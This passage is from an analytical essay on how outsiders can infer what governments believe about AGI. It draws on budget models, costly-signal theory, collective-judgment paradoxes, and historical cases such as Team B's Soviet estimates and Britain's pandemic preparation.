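*Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure* (Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues, 2023) used a related approach on California's high-speed railway. In November 2008, 52.6% of voters approved nearly $10 billion in bonds to start funding it. The planners had known that the project would probably go to a vote, so they had reason to put stations where they would win support.

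Fajgelbaum and colleagues first modelled how the line would change real incomes in 7,866 census tracts, and compared the results with how each tract voted. An extra 0.03 to 0.10 percentage points of expected income gain raised local support for the line by about one percentage point. They then produced hundreds of alternative designs by moving one station at a time. One design moves the downtown Los Angeles station towards Anaheim. Downtown residents backed the line so strongly that making them worse off would have lost few votes, while residents near the new site were easier to win over. The move would therefore have gained votes but lowered total income. The planners didn't choose it, so there must be a limit to how much they valued votes. Other rejected designs would have raised income but lost votes, which shows that the planners valued votes at least somewhat.

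Between these limits, the planners acted as if they would give up income gains of about 0.89% for one more percentage point of the vote. Planners with no interest in votes would have put more stations near the dense centres of Los Angeles and San Francisco, where support was already secure. That would have raised the project's expected gross economic benefits by 15% to 25%.

The 0.89% assumes that the planners believed the cost forecasts published in 2008. Using the state's more pessimistic 2022 forecasts instead, Fajgelbaum and colleagues got 0.14%. The station locations are the same in both calculations, so the change in assumed beliefs alone makes the planners look less than one-sixth as eager for votes. Some rejected designs would have increased both votes and income, and in the model only mistakes in the planners' expectations can account for their rejection. A local obstacle missing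 from the model, such as expensive land, could produce the same pattern, and Fajgelbaum and colleagues call the omission of such factors their estimator's main shortcoming.

The freeway and railway studies infer what officials wanted by assuming what they believed. To infer whether a government expects AGI, an analyst has to do the reverse and assume what the government wants. People agree much less about what governments want from AI than about the value of a shorter commute.

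### Why a budget does not reveal a probability

Consider a government that spends money on preventing an AI catastrophe as long as each extra dollar saves at least a dollar. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *L* the loss in dollars, and *e* the fraction of the risk that one more dollar would remove. The expected loss is *p* × *L*, and another dollar reduces it by *p* × *L* × *e*. The most useful work comes first, so *e* falls as spending rises. The government stops when the next dollar only just pays for itself:

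*p* × *L* × *e* = 1

Suppose *L* is $10 trillion. A government that puts the probability *p* at 10% will stop spending when *e* has fallen to 10⁻¹², or one part in a trillion, while one that puts it at 0.1% will stop at 10⁻¹⁰. Both governments can still choose the same budget. If the last dollar removes a fraction *c*/*S* of the risk when total spending is *S*, a government stops at *S* = *p* × *L* × *c*. With *c* at 0.0001 for the first government and 0.01 for the second, each spends $100 million.

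The first government fears a catastrophe but doubts that money will do much to prevent it. At the point where it stops spending, it thinks a further billion dollars spent equally well would remove only 0.1% of the risk. The second government thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, but that a further billion spent equally well would remove 10% of the risk. The first government's estimate of the danger is 100 times the second's, but an outsider who sees only that each spends $100 million can't tell which government holds which view.

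The loss, *L*, is also uncertain. A government that counts deaths abroad, or the interests of people not yet born, will use a larger *L* than one that counts only its own economy. All four governments in the table are at their stopping points.

| Probability of catastrophe | Loss | Fraction of risk removed by the last dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 trillion | 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1% | $10 trillion | 10⁻¹⁰ |
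| 1% | $100 trillion | 10⁻¹² |
| 50% | $2 trillion | 10⁻¹² |

A budget of zero is also ambiguous. It implies that the government expects even the first dollar to save less than a dollar, so *p* must be below 1/(*L* × *e*). With a loss of $10 trillion and a first dollar that removes 10⁻¹⁰ of the risk, the government must put the probability below 0.1%. If the first dollar removes only 10⁻¹², the limit is 10%. If officials think nothing they could buy would help, *e* is zero, and they could be certain of catastrophe and still spend nothing. The online reader who took official inaction as proof of disbelief was in effect assuming a fairly large *e*.

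The reasoning above assumes that a government compares costs and benefits at the margin, which makes an outsider's task look easier than it is. Few governments make that comparison consistently, and almost none could state their own *e* for AI.

Some choices are easier to interpret because they resemble bets. For example, a hypothetical ministry that needs translators could sign a ten-year contract for $100 million, or pay $15 million a year and stop whenever machines can do the work. The yearly arrangement is cheaper if the need lasts less than six years and eight months, so a ministry that signs the long contract to save money expects to need the translators, on average, for longer than that. This inference doesn't require estimating how bad a catastrophe would be or how well prevention works. The contract is weaker evidence about AGI than about translation, because machines could take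 over translation long before they matched people at other work. The ministry might also have signed because a union insisted on job security.

### When a cost makes an act believable

Governments can say things they don't believe at little risk, so analysts usually look for costly signals. *Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this idea to AI. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will bring the sender political, reputational or monetary losses if the sender backs down or fails to make good on a promise or threat.

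A costly act is evidence of a belief only if the cost would deter governments that lack the belief but not those that hold it. Suppose any government that licenses AI developers gains goodwill abroad worth $2 billion. A government that fears a catastrophe also expects $2 billion worth of extra safety, so it values licensing at $4 billion. If licensing costs $1 billion, both kinds of government will adopt it, and if it costs $5 billion, neither will. Adoption distinguishes the fearful government from the other only if the cost is between $2 billion and $4 billion.

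CSET describes four ways a signal can be costly, which differ as evidence of belief. A government ties its hands when it makes a public commitment, for example by voting for a measure in an international body. It suffers a penalty only if it breaks its word, so a government that never wanted to do the forbidden thing gives up almost nothing by committing. Sunk costs are incurred from the start, as with licensing requirements or large facilities for testing AI. A government that builds a test facility has spent the money whatever happens next, which suggests that it expects to use the facility, though perhaps on ordinary software.

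Instalment costs are paid repeatedly after the promise is made, such as the yearly cost of accounting for the AI chips in data centres. Each renewal is a new decision, so it gives more recent evidence than the original promise. Reducible costs are paid up front but can shrink over time depending on what the sender does. CSET's examples include investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret. Such models may also be better products, so a government or company might invest in them without worrying about catastrophe.

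CSET examines intentions, such as whether a state will respect a limit on military AI. Intentions differ from forecasts, because a government can be determined to license AI developers and still think AGI is 50 years away.

A policy's downsides are also evidence of what officials believe only if the officials expected them. CSET observes that signals can be costly by accident. When the United States promotes "democratic AI", meaning AI development that respects human rights and privacy, it risks a breach with partners who don't share those principles and exposes itself to charges of hypocrisy. If American officials didn't foresee these risks, taking them isn't evidence of how strongly the officials believed anything.

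CSET also notes that not all signals are intentional, and the unintentional ones can be more useful to an outsider. When officials want an act to be noticed, they choose it partly for its effect on the audience. A government that only wanted to look concerned might also hold a summit, televise a signing or set up a task force like Trump's. An internal order to move 50 staff from one intelligence desk to another is less likely to be for show, because it isn't meant for outsiders. But outsiders seldom hear about such orders until years later, and some leaks are deliberate.

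Even a large, well-documented act can have too many possible purposes to show what a government believes. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that broadly capable AI models make it cheaper to turn civilian systems to military uses, which makes it harder for other states to tell why a country is developing them. A state that builds a huge computing centre might be preparing for AGI or cyberwarfare, improving its weather forecasts, or seeking votes in a regional election.

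### Whether a government has beliefs at all

So far this section has treated the government as a single chooser with one *p*. In 1992 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle objected to talking about legislatures this way, saying that Congress is a "they", not an "it". *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler, 2017) sets out his argument. When a bill passes, outsiders learn that a majority in each chamber preferred it to the existing law, but they don't learn why, and each member may have several reasons. One legislator might support a safety measure because they think it will work, and another because they think it will look good even though it won't work.

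A majority may not have a stable preference. For example, three equal blocs might be choosing between licences for AI companies, a research fund and no action. The first bloc ranks them in that order. The second prefers the fund, then no action, then licences. The third prefers no action, then licences, then the fund. Two of the three blocs prefer licences to the fund, two prefer the fund to no action, and two prefer no action to licences. If the chamber first votes between the fund and no action, the fund wins and then loses to licences. If it first votes between licences and the fund, licences win and then lose to no action. Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore change the result without any member's beliefs changing.

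Many lawyers share this kind of scepticism. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds that several rival schools of legal interpretation agree that Congress has no subjective intention on the hard questions that usually reach the courts.

Doerfler accepts Shepsle's conclusion but rejects his reason for it. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit even if most of its members have never heard of the case, because they have agreed to leave legal strategy to the general counsel. A group's intention therefore depends on an arrangement by which some people decide for the rest, not on the sum of its members' attitudes. Members of Congress have not agreed to let a bill's sponsors speak for them, so in Doerfler's view Congress rarely intends anything beyond enacting the text.

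Doerfler writes about intentions, but the test is also useful for beliefs. A ministry that has assigned AI forecasts to one office, and uses those forecasts to plan, comes much closer to having a belief about AGI than a parliament does. If the office has said AGI will arrive by 2035 and other departments use that date, it is reasonable to say that the ministry expects AGI by then.

### A committee that rejects its own conclusion

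A group can have incoherent beliefs even when each member's beliefs are coherent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate this with a court of three judges. A defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no contract, and the third finds both. A majority finds a contract and a majority finds a breach, but only one judge finds the defendant liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

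A legislative committee could face the same problem over AI. Suppose its three members agree that they should vote for a safety fund only if AGI is near and spending would help.

| | AGI is near | Spending would help | Vote for the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The fund fails by two votes to one. A newspaper might report that the committee doesn't take AGI seriously, although two of its three members think AGI is near. If the committee had voted on each of the two premises and used those results to decide on the fund, it would have passed without anyone changing their mind.

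With three premises, the gap between what majorities believe and how the group votes can be wider. List and Pettit describe employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A different majority accepts each of three premises: the danger is serious, the device would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects one of the premises, so they vote unanimously against the device. The same pattern could plausibly explain why a legislature that worries about AI doesn't fund safety research when the money would have to come from another public programme.

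The opposite error is also possible. Suppose all three members of a committee vote to fund a computing centre, one because they think AGI is near, another because they think China is ahead, and the third because they think it would bring jobs to their home district. Each rejects the other two reasons. An outsider who inferred from the unanimous vote that the committee expected AGI soon would be wrong about two of them.

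List and Pettit prove that changing the voting rule does not, in general, remove the problem. No procedure can turn every possible combination of rational individual judgments into a rational collective set while also treating all members and all propositions alike. Groups avoid the problem by relaxing one of these requirements, for example by always voting on the premises or by deferring to a chair.

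Their proof concerns yes-or-no judgments, but the idea of a group belief fails for probabilities too. Suppose two officials agree that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. One puts its probability at 20% and thinks another dollar would remove 10⁻¹³ of the risk, so the dollar would save 20 cents in expected losses. The other puts the probability at 0.5% and the effect at 10⁻¹¹, so the dollar would save 50 cents. Both oppose spending the dollar because they expect it to save less than a dollar. But averaging their probabilities and averaging their estimates of the effect makes the same dollar appear to save more than $5, and so to be worth spending.

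### Routine and bargaining inside a government

Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes three ways to explain government action. The first treats a nation as a single rational actor pursuing goals. The second treats its actions as the output of large organizations following established routines. The third treats them as the result of bargaining among officials with different aims, who may end up with an outcome none of them intended.

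Allison compares the outsider to someone who watches chess moves on a screen without seeing who makes them. The viewer would naturally assume that one player is trying to win, but after several games the moves might make more sense if separate organizations controlled the pieces and each followed its own procedures, or if several players were bargaining over every turn. In the 1960s, American officials were puzzled that the Soviet Union was paying for an expensive missile defence while relations were improving. Allison points out that this is puzzling only if a single Soviet decision-maker chose both policies.

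According to Allison, organizations follow routines that prepare them for standard scenarios, and don't try to estimate the probabilities of future events. The US Air Force's Tactical Air Command designed aircraft and trained pilots to fight enemy aircraft, even though supporting ground troops in Vietnam was a more probable task. An outsider who inferred the command's forecast from its equipment would have been wrong.

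By December 7, 1941, the commander of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor had received a war warning, news that Japanese embassies had orders to destroy their code machines, and a report that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. Yet the Navy's activity that day was the same as on the day before, so anyone judging from its behaviour would have concluded that no warnings had arrived.

Budgets also follow routine. Allison writes that organizations take last year's budget as a base and adjust it slightly, and that they care about their share as well as the total. John F. Kennedy's first budget gave the Air Force about 4% more money, but the Air Force protested because its share of defence spending had fallen. If officials decided tomorrow that AI safety deserved ten times its present funding, but their budget process limited increases to 10% a year, they would need 25 years to reach that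 level. After five years, the budget would have grown by about 61%, and an outsider could easily conclude that the officials were only mildly interested in AI safety.

Disputes between agencies cause delays too. On October 4, 1962, American officials approved a spy flight over western Cuba, where they suspected that the Soviet Union was installing missiles. The State Department argued for less risky methods such as drones, and the Air Force and the CIA fought over whose pilots should fly. The successful flight took place on October 14. Someone who dated the officials' suspicions from the flight would have been at least ten days late, even though the officials considered the crisis urgent. Legislation on AI usually moves more slowly, so dating a government's beliefs from its laws could produce a larger error.

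Historians have disputed Allison's account of the crisis. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* reviews the 1999 edition of Allison's book, co-written with Philip Zelikow, and contends that it fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved. Another problem is that an analyst who is free to switch between Allison's models of rational choice, routine and bargaining can explain almost anything afterwards. It is safer to use the models as a list of rival explanations to rule out before inferring a belief.

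Governments may also lack the means to act on a belief. According to *Public perceptions, fiscal realities, and freeway planning the California case* (1995), California's freeway programme declined because the state ran out of money for increasingly expensive roads, although people commonly think that public opposition led politicians to abandon their plans in the 1970s. The programme had been in serious decline for nearly a decade when the state formally renounced its 1959 plan in 1975. A government may similarly want to test frontier models but fail to hire anyone who can do it, when AI companies offer the same people far higher salaries.

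Secrecy can hide a government's actions. An intelligence agency that expected AGI soon might spend heavily on watching foreign laboratories without publishing the amount. But anyone can defend any theory about a government's beliefs by supposing that the evidence is secret. A secret programme large enough to reshape an economy would still need buildings, electricity and many employees, some of which would probably be noticed.

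### The case for "as if" beliefs

One response to these problems is to describe how an institution behaves without trying to establish what anyone in it thinks. McFadden looked for a rule that the highway division behaved as if it followed. Fajgelbaum and colleagues explicitly used a single hypothetical planner to represent years of argument among politicians and engineers. Saying that a government acts as if it expects AGI by 2035 is useful if it helps predict the government's next budget, even if no official has ever named that year.

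Philosophers and lawyers make versions of this defence. Beck describes functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, outputs and other states. On that view, it doesn't matter much whether a brain or a ministry plays the role. *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation* distinguishes realist from instrumentalist notions of legislative intent. On the realist notion, intentions help to cause a statute. Doerfler recommends treating Congress's intentions as a useful fiction and interpreting a law as if it had a single author.

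The defence works while conditions stay the same but can fail when they change. If the two governments that each spent $100 million carry on as before, either description would predict next year's figure. Suppose instead that an alarming accident leads both to raise their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points. The frightened government goes from 10% to 20% and doubles its spending to $200 million. The calm one goes from 0.1% to 10.1% and increases its spending 101-fold, to $10.1 billion. An analyst who had attributed the wrong belief to either government would mispredict its spending by $9.9 billion.

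Similarly, an analyst might say that the three-member committee acts as if AGI were distant. If a new research proposal persuades Member 1 that spending would help, the committee will approve the fund, although nobody has changed their mind about AGI. The analyst would wrongly report that the committee's timeline had suddenly shortened.

An "as if" belief is more trustworthy if it fits several kinds of decision, and especially if it predicts how a government reacts to news. A government that acts as if AGI is near in its hiring, long contracts and defence planning probably contains many people who think so. If only one programme fits, that programme may have a simpler explanation.

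### What makes an act telling

An institution's choices are most informative when the people who make them lose something by doing so. Taking money from a popular programme to pay for AI safety is stronger evidence of a minister's beliefs than announcing a plan for a successor to fund, because the cut will draw complaints from voters and colleagues. The amount of money alone is a poor guide, since a minister may lose less support by spending a billion dollars from a growing budget than by closing one small office in a marginal constituency.

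An act also reveals more about a government's beliefs when there are few other reasons for it. Chips, laboratories and power stations have many uses, and nearly every country wants them. If a government practised shutting down a frontier model that had escaped its developer's control, the exercise would be harder to explain unless its officials believed such an escape could happen. Even then, they might be preparing for a very small chance of it, as Beyer urged Congress to do.

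The decision should be recent, and its date may differ from when the public sees the result. Timing matters more for AI than for freeways because expectations about AGI have changed greatly within two or three years, while the EU budget that von der Leyen complained about was already about five years old. A decision to continue a programme can reveal more than the original decision if somebody really reconsidered it, but Allison warns that organizations often continue programmes after the costs have exceeded the benefits.

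Finally, for an action to show what people believe, they must have been able to do something else. An agency that publishes a report on AI risk because a statute requires one reveals very little about its beliefs by doing so. Its officials may reveal more by what they put in the report, if the statute left that to them and they knew their superiors would have preferred something milder.

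## Past cases where private beliefs later became known

An outsider who infers officials' beliefs from their acts can credit them with an expectation they don't hold (a false positive) or miss one they do (a false negative). Nobody can count these mistakes for AI yet, because most records of what officials privately expect are still closed. But for several older dangers, archives have opened or public inquiries have questioned the people involved.

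### What persuaded the White House during the Berlin Crisis

Between 1958 and 1963, the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) used more than 18,000 declassified documents to measure what made the White House think the Soviets were willing to use force.

To identify hostile actions, the researchers started with the 14,178 articles the New York Times published on Berlin in those years. They read the 1,601 that used words such as "seize" or "ambush" and found 91 hostile military events. Eighty-one of these involved military convoys or transports being stopped or detained. The others included seven nuclear or missile tests and the building of the Berlin Wall. The researchers drew private statements from 3,977 classified State Department cables, and public statements from 10,715 translated broadcasts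 and press releases. To see how the White House interpreted these actions and statements, they used another 3,726 documents from the Eisenhower and Kennedy presidential libraries.

Katagiri and Min split the documents into 300-word segments and classified about 1,900 by hand, according to whether they showed Soviet willingness to fight over Berlin. They trained a statistical model on these to classify the rest, then tested whether the White House produced more documents expressing concern in weeks with more threats or hostile actions. It produced about 2.5 such documents a week on average, and the table gives changes as percentages of that average. The ranges cover versions of the analysis with and without controls for elections, other disputes and the change of president.

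| One additional signal | Immediate change | Long-run change |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | +4.5% to +6.3% | +11.6% to +16.5% |
| Private threat by a senior official | +2.1% to +3.3% | +5.4% to +8.4% |
| Private threat by anyone | +0.6% to +1.0% | +1.6% to +2.6% |
| Public threat by a senior official | +0.7% to +1.1% | +1.8% to +2.8% |
| Public threat by anyone | −0.4% to −0.2% | −1.1% to −0.6% |

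Soviet actions affected White House concern most, and the effects of public threats were too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. Katagiri and Min attribute this partly to noise, because Soviet officials spoke in public constantly and to many audiences, so the threat level of their public statements varied more than that of their private ones. Even a hostile action added only about 0.4 of a document in the long run, by the largest estimate. The method also assumes that when threats and White House concern rose in the same week, the threats caused the concern.

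The study measures what persuaded American officials, not whether their beliefs were true. It doesn't test, for example, whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would have fought over Berlin. The record of a private conversation he had in August 1961 could reasonably support either belief. He said that the Soviet Union would certainly go to war if the allies forced their way through to the city, but also that it would be ridiculous for 200 million people to die over two million Berliners.

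Governments can misread actions too. In October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, the Nixon administration put all US military commands on high alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve. The alert was a serious step, but it puzzled many Soviet leaders, who wrongly decided that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. People who find a ban on chip sales more convincing than a speech about AGI are reasoning as the White House did over Berlin, and they can misjudge the ban's purpose as the Soviet leaders misjudged the alert's.

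### Personal impressions and weapon counts

Officials in the same government also disagree about what a rival's actions mean. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how officials judged an adversary's long-term intentions. She examined British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

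Political leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side. Carter met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in June 1979 and reported that they had developed a better sense of each other "as leaders and as men". When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter felt personally deceived and concluded that the Soviets were bent on expansion. An invasion is about as strong a signal as a state can send, but it did not change the minds of his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, or his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Vance thought the Soviets had acted mainly for defensive reasons, and Brzezinski had already believed in a Soviet "grand design" for months.

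Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev after four summits and cited those meetings when explaining why he thought Soviet aims had changed. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had much less contact with Gorbachev. Even after seeing the Soviet Union accept a treaty on American terms and withdraw from Afghanistan, Weinberger thought it might not have given up its aggressive designs.

Intelligence agencies mostly judged intentions from military strength, which they had the staff and equipment to track. In Yarhi-Milo's account, American agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger also expected Soviet policy to be more aggressive. Their reasoning was sometimes circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces and then used those estimates to infer intentions. An analyst of AI could do the same by assuming that China is racing to AGI, counting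 its unexplained data centres as part of the race, and then citing them as proof.

Yarhi-Milo doesn't ask which officials were right, because that would require establishing what the adversaries' leaders really intended. But later events count against some of the officials' judgments. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, gave weight to private assurances from Adolf Hitler that Hitler later broke. In April 1938, Britain's military chiefs estimated from the rate of German rearmament that Germany would not be ready to fight before January 1942, but Germany started the war in September 1939. They had assumed that Hitler would wait until his forces were ready by the chiefs' standards, so they missed an intention he already had. Reagan's trust in Gorbachev worked out much better, though he, like Chamberlain, had relied on personal impressions.

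### Soviet defence spending and Team B

US officials did not believe the defence budget that Soviet leaders published, so CIA analysts counted Soviet weapons, troops and activities and estimated their cost. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate of the total in roubles. It had previously put defence at 6% to 8% of Soviet gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the economy produced, and now put it at 11% to 13%.

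Most of the increase came from a correction to prices. Soviet factories needed many more roubles to produce a given weapon than analysts had assumed, so the Soviet Union had about the same forces as analysts had thought but was paying about twice as much for them. Some critics thought prices could not explain the whole increase. As CIA director, William Colby had testified that equipment and construction had fallen to about 20% of Soviet defence spending by 1972. The revised estimates put that share at about 40% since 1970. Because the estimated total had also doubled, the estimated cost of equipment and construction had roughly quadrupled.

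The higher total could mean that Soviet leaders were willing to give up an eighth of their economy for military power, or that their arms industry was inefficient and they didn't know how much it was costing them. The total is evidence about their expectations of war only in the first case, and choosing between the two requires knowing what the leaders thought they were spending. *The Embattled Soviet Economy*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that estimates still differed in 1989. The Soviet defence minister said 3% of GNP, Gorbachev said 9%, and the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency said 15% to 17%. The Committee on the Present Danger, an American group that had campaigned against détente with the Soviet Union, said 23% to 25%. A government's AI budget could similarly double because chips or engineers had become more expensive, without any change in what its officials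 expected from AI.

Different measures also gave different impressions of where Soviet policy was heading. The CIA estimated what Soviet military activities would have cost at American prices, which measured the size of the Soviet effort rather than its burden on the economy. By this measure, Soviet spending exceeded US spending by 50% in 1976, the widest gap of the period, and by about 15% in 1983. Yet defence's share of Soviet GNP rose from 12–14% in the early 1970s to 15–17% in the early 1980s, because military spending grew faster than the economy. In 1986 the two agencies concluded that the growth of Soviet military spending had begun to slow in 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, suggested that Soviet leaders might have found the external threat manageable and their existing level of weapons purchases sufficient.

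In 1976, some of President Ford's outside intelligence advisers thought the CIA was too relaxed about Soviet intentions. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, let a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, write a competing estimate from the same secret data. Its report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), described an intense Soviet military build-up and concluded that within ten years the Soviets might expect to have enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly.

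Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, compares Team B's report with what became known later. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B also overestimated the accuracy of two Soviet missiles and predicted a mobile missile defence system that never appeared. It denied that the needs of the civilian economy were restraining Soviet strategic forces, or were likely to soon, but Soviet leaders had just cut the growth rate of military spending and did not raise it again for nine years. Garthoff had a stake in the dispute because he had been a CIA analyst of the Soviet Union, but that doesn't affect the bomber figures.

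American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without sound. Team B also treated this as ominous, although the lack of evidence was at least weak evidence against such a programme. Anyone who treats both evidence and its absence as signs of a secret AGI project is making the same error.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* said outside review was legitimate and some of Team B's criticisms were valid, particularly those on technical intelligence. It objected that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. The committee did not try to judge whose estimates were correct. The CIA's internal comment, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called Team B's charge of consistent underestimation far too simplistic, but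 agreed that intelligence agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives.

The official estimates had in fact erred in both directions, as Garthoff's figures show.

| Estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, estimated 1955–57 | 700–800 | At most 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, estimated 1957 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| Intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, estimated 1964 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
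| Intercontinental missiles by mid-1976, estimated 1966 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |
| Backfire bombers by 1984, estimated by Team B in 1976 | 500 | 235 |

The estimates of the 1950s were too high partly because analysts had little information and thought it prudent to assume the worst. In the 1960s they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted missiles only to deter an attack, and that a few hundred would be enough. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and was building more than 1,000. In both decades analysts filled a gap in the evidence with a guess about what the Soviet government wanted.

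American analysts also misread the purpose of some Soviet spending. They were perplexed that the Soviet Union spent heavily on air defences that were ineffective against US strategic bombers, and some wrongly guessed that one of the systems must be for shooting down missiles. Strategic bombers were the threat that most concerned Washington, but Soviet planners also had to think about other aircraft based in Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The spending made sense once analysts considered those aircraft too.

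Soviet leaders' beliefs about winning a nuclear war are harder to establish than the number of bombers they had. Garthoff says no evidence has emerged that they were ever confident of surviving and winning such a war, but that the debate still cannot be fully resolved. Team B's view of Soviet intentions therefore looks like a false positive, though this is less certain than for its weapons forecasts.

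### A pandemic that officials expected

Before 2020 the British government ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest dangers it faced and said so in print. Its 2015 National Risk Register put the chance of an influenza pandemic within five years at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, and gave it the highest score for impact. The 2017 edition said that such a pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in the United Kingdom. These documents came from a formal process for comparing risks, so they are good evidence of what the government as an institution expected. (Some governments now include AI in their registers.)

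Preparations fell well short of that assessment. In October 2016 officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans were not sufficient. They had still not acted on many of the lessons when covid-19 arrived. The Guardian calculated from official accounts that the health department's pandemic stockpile fell in value from £831 million in 2013 to £506 million in 2019, though expired or cheaper medicines could explain some of the fall. An observer who saw only the shrinking stockpile might have concluded that ministers no longer took the risk seriously.

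The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which could compel witnesses to give evidence, published its first report in July 2024. It found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, dealt with influenza, and paid too little attention to stopping a disease from spreading. The inquiry also found that preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had drawn staff and money away from pandemic work. The no-deal preparations had a deadline, so officials could move people to them without changing their minds about influenza.

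The spending revealed more about the kind of pandemic officials expected. From 2006 the health department spent about £560 million on two antiviral drugs for influenza, which would have been an odd choice if the government had been worried mainly about coronaviruses. According to the 2017 register, a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people, but covid-19 killed more than 200,000 in the United Kingdom. If an outsider had inferred from the lack of mass testing capacity that the government didn't expect a disease like covid-19, they would have been right.

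In a similar case, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019, an exercise in which travellers brought a new influenza virus from China. In the scenario, which was not a forecast, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Twelve states and 19 federal departments and agencies took part. A draft report that October recorded confusion over who was in charge, insufficient funding for the federal response, and too little domestic capacity to make protective equipment. Meanwhile, the main federal grant for state and local health emergency preparedness had fallen from about $940 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2019, before adjusting for inflation.

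The US government had rehearsed its response to a pandemic and recorded the gaps it found, but most were still open when a real pandemic began months later. The exercise cost little compared with closing the gaps, and it mostly needed the cooperation of people who already worked on pandemic preparedness. More money for masks or factories had to compete with everything else in the budget.

Britain and the United States feared a pandemic but did not prepare for one, which makes official inaction on AI weaker evidence that governments do not believe it is dangerous. Inaction would be strong evidence only if governments almost always prepared for the dangers they feared.

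### How far a new technology differs

Influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so planners could estimate how often they occur and how many masks, beds and drugs a bad one would require. A health ministry could hold a fairly definite belief about influenza because it had a standard process for forming one. Nobody has seen AGI arrive, and experts disagree about whether and when it will. Many ministries may have no comparable process for AGI, in which case it is a mistake to look for a hidden forecast behind their budgets.

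False negatives are more likely for AI than for pandemics because there are no agreed precautions for AI. A government that fears a pandemic can buy masks, but one that fears losing control of an AI system has no equivalent to buy. False positives are also more likely, because governments want computing centres for many reasons but have little reason to stockpile masks unless they expect an outbreak.

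Intercontinental missiles are a closer precedent in one respect, because they too were once new and no country had a record of deploying them. From 1954 until early 1957, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have its first operational missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviets tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Garthoff describes the reaction as somewhat panicked. Analysts changed the date to 1958 or 1959 and forecast the hundreds of missiles that never appeared. They had wrongly inferred from real Soviet achievements that Moscow had decided to build missiles as fast as it could. Analysts could make the same error about Chinese policy after seeing an impressive new Chinese AI model.

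The estimates may also have influenced the Soviet intentions they described. Garthoff criticizes American analysts for treating those intentions as fixed, when Soviet leaders were partly reacting to American forces, which in turn depended on the estimates. Similarly, if Washington wrongly concluded that Beijing was racing to AGI and started a crash programme in response, Beijing would have a reason to start racing.

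The Soviet Union stopped testing its intercontinental missile for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959. US Air Force intelligence concluded that the missile worked and was already being deployed. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the engineers had run into problems, and satellite photographs in 1961 showed that they were right. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of the bulky first model and wait for a better one. Likewise, a government that buys few AI chips in 2026 may doubt that AGI is coming, or it may expect much better chips in two years.

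## What public budgets show

Democratic governments publish most of what they plan to spend on AI, and the figures show far more money going into building and using it than into studying what it might do. This gap is hard to interpret because officials can have reasons to spend this way whether or not they fear AI.

### The American testing office

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main US government office for testing frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, and the Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also had a $10 million loan, spread over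 two years, from a federal fund for modernizing government technology, which brought its total for 2026 to about $15 million.

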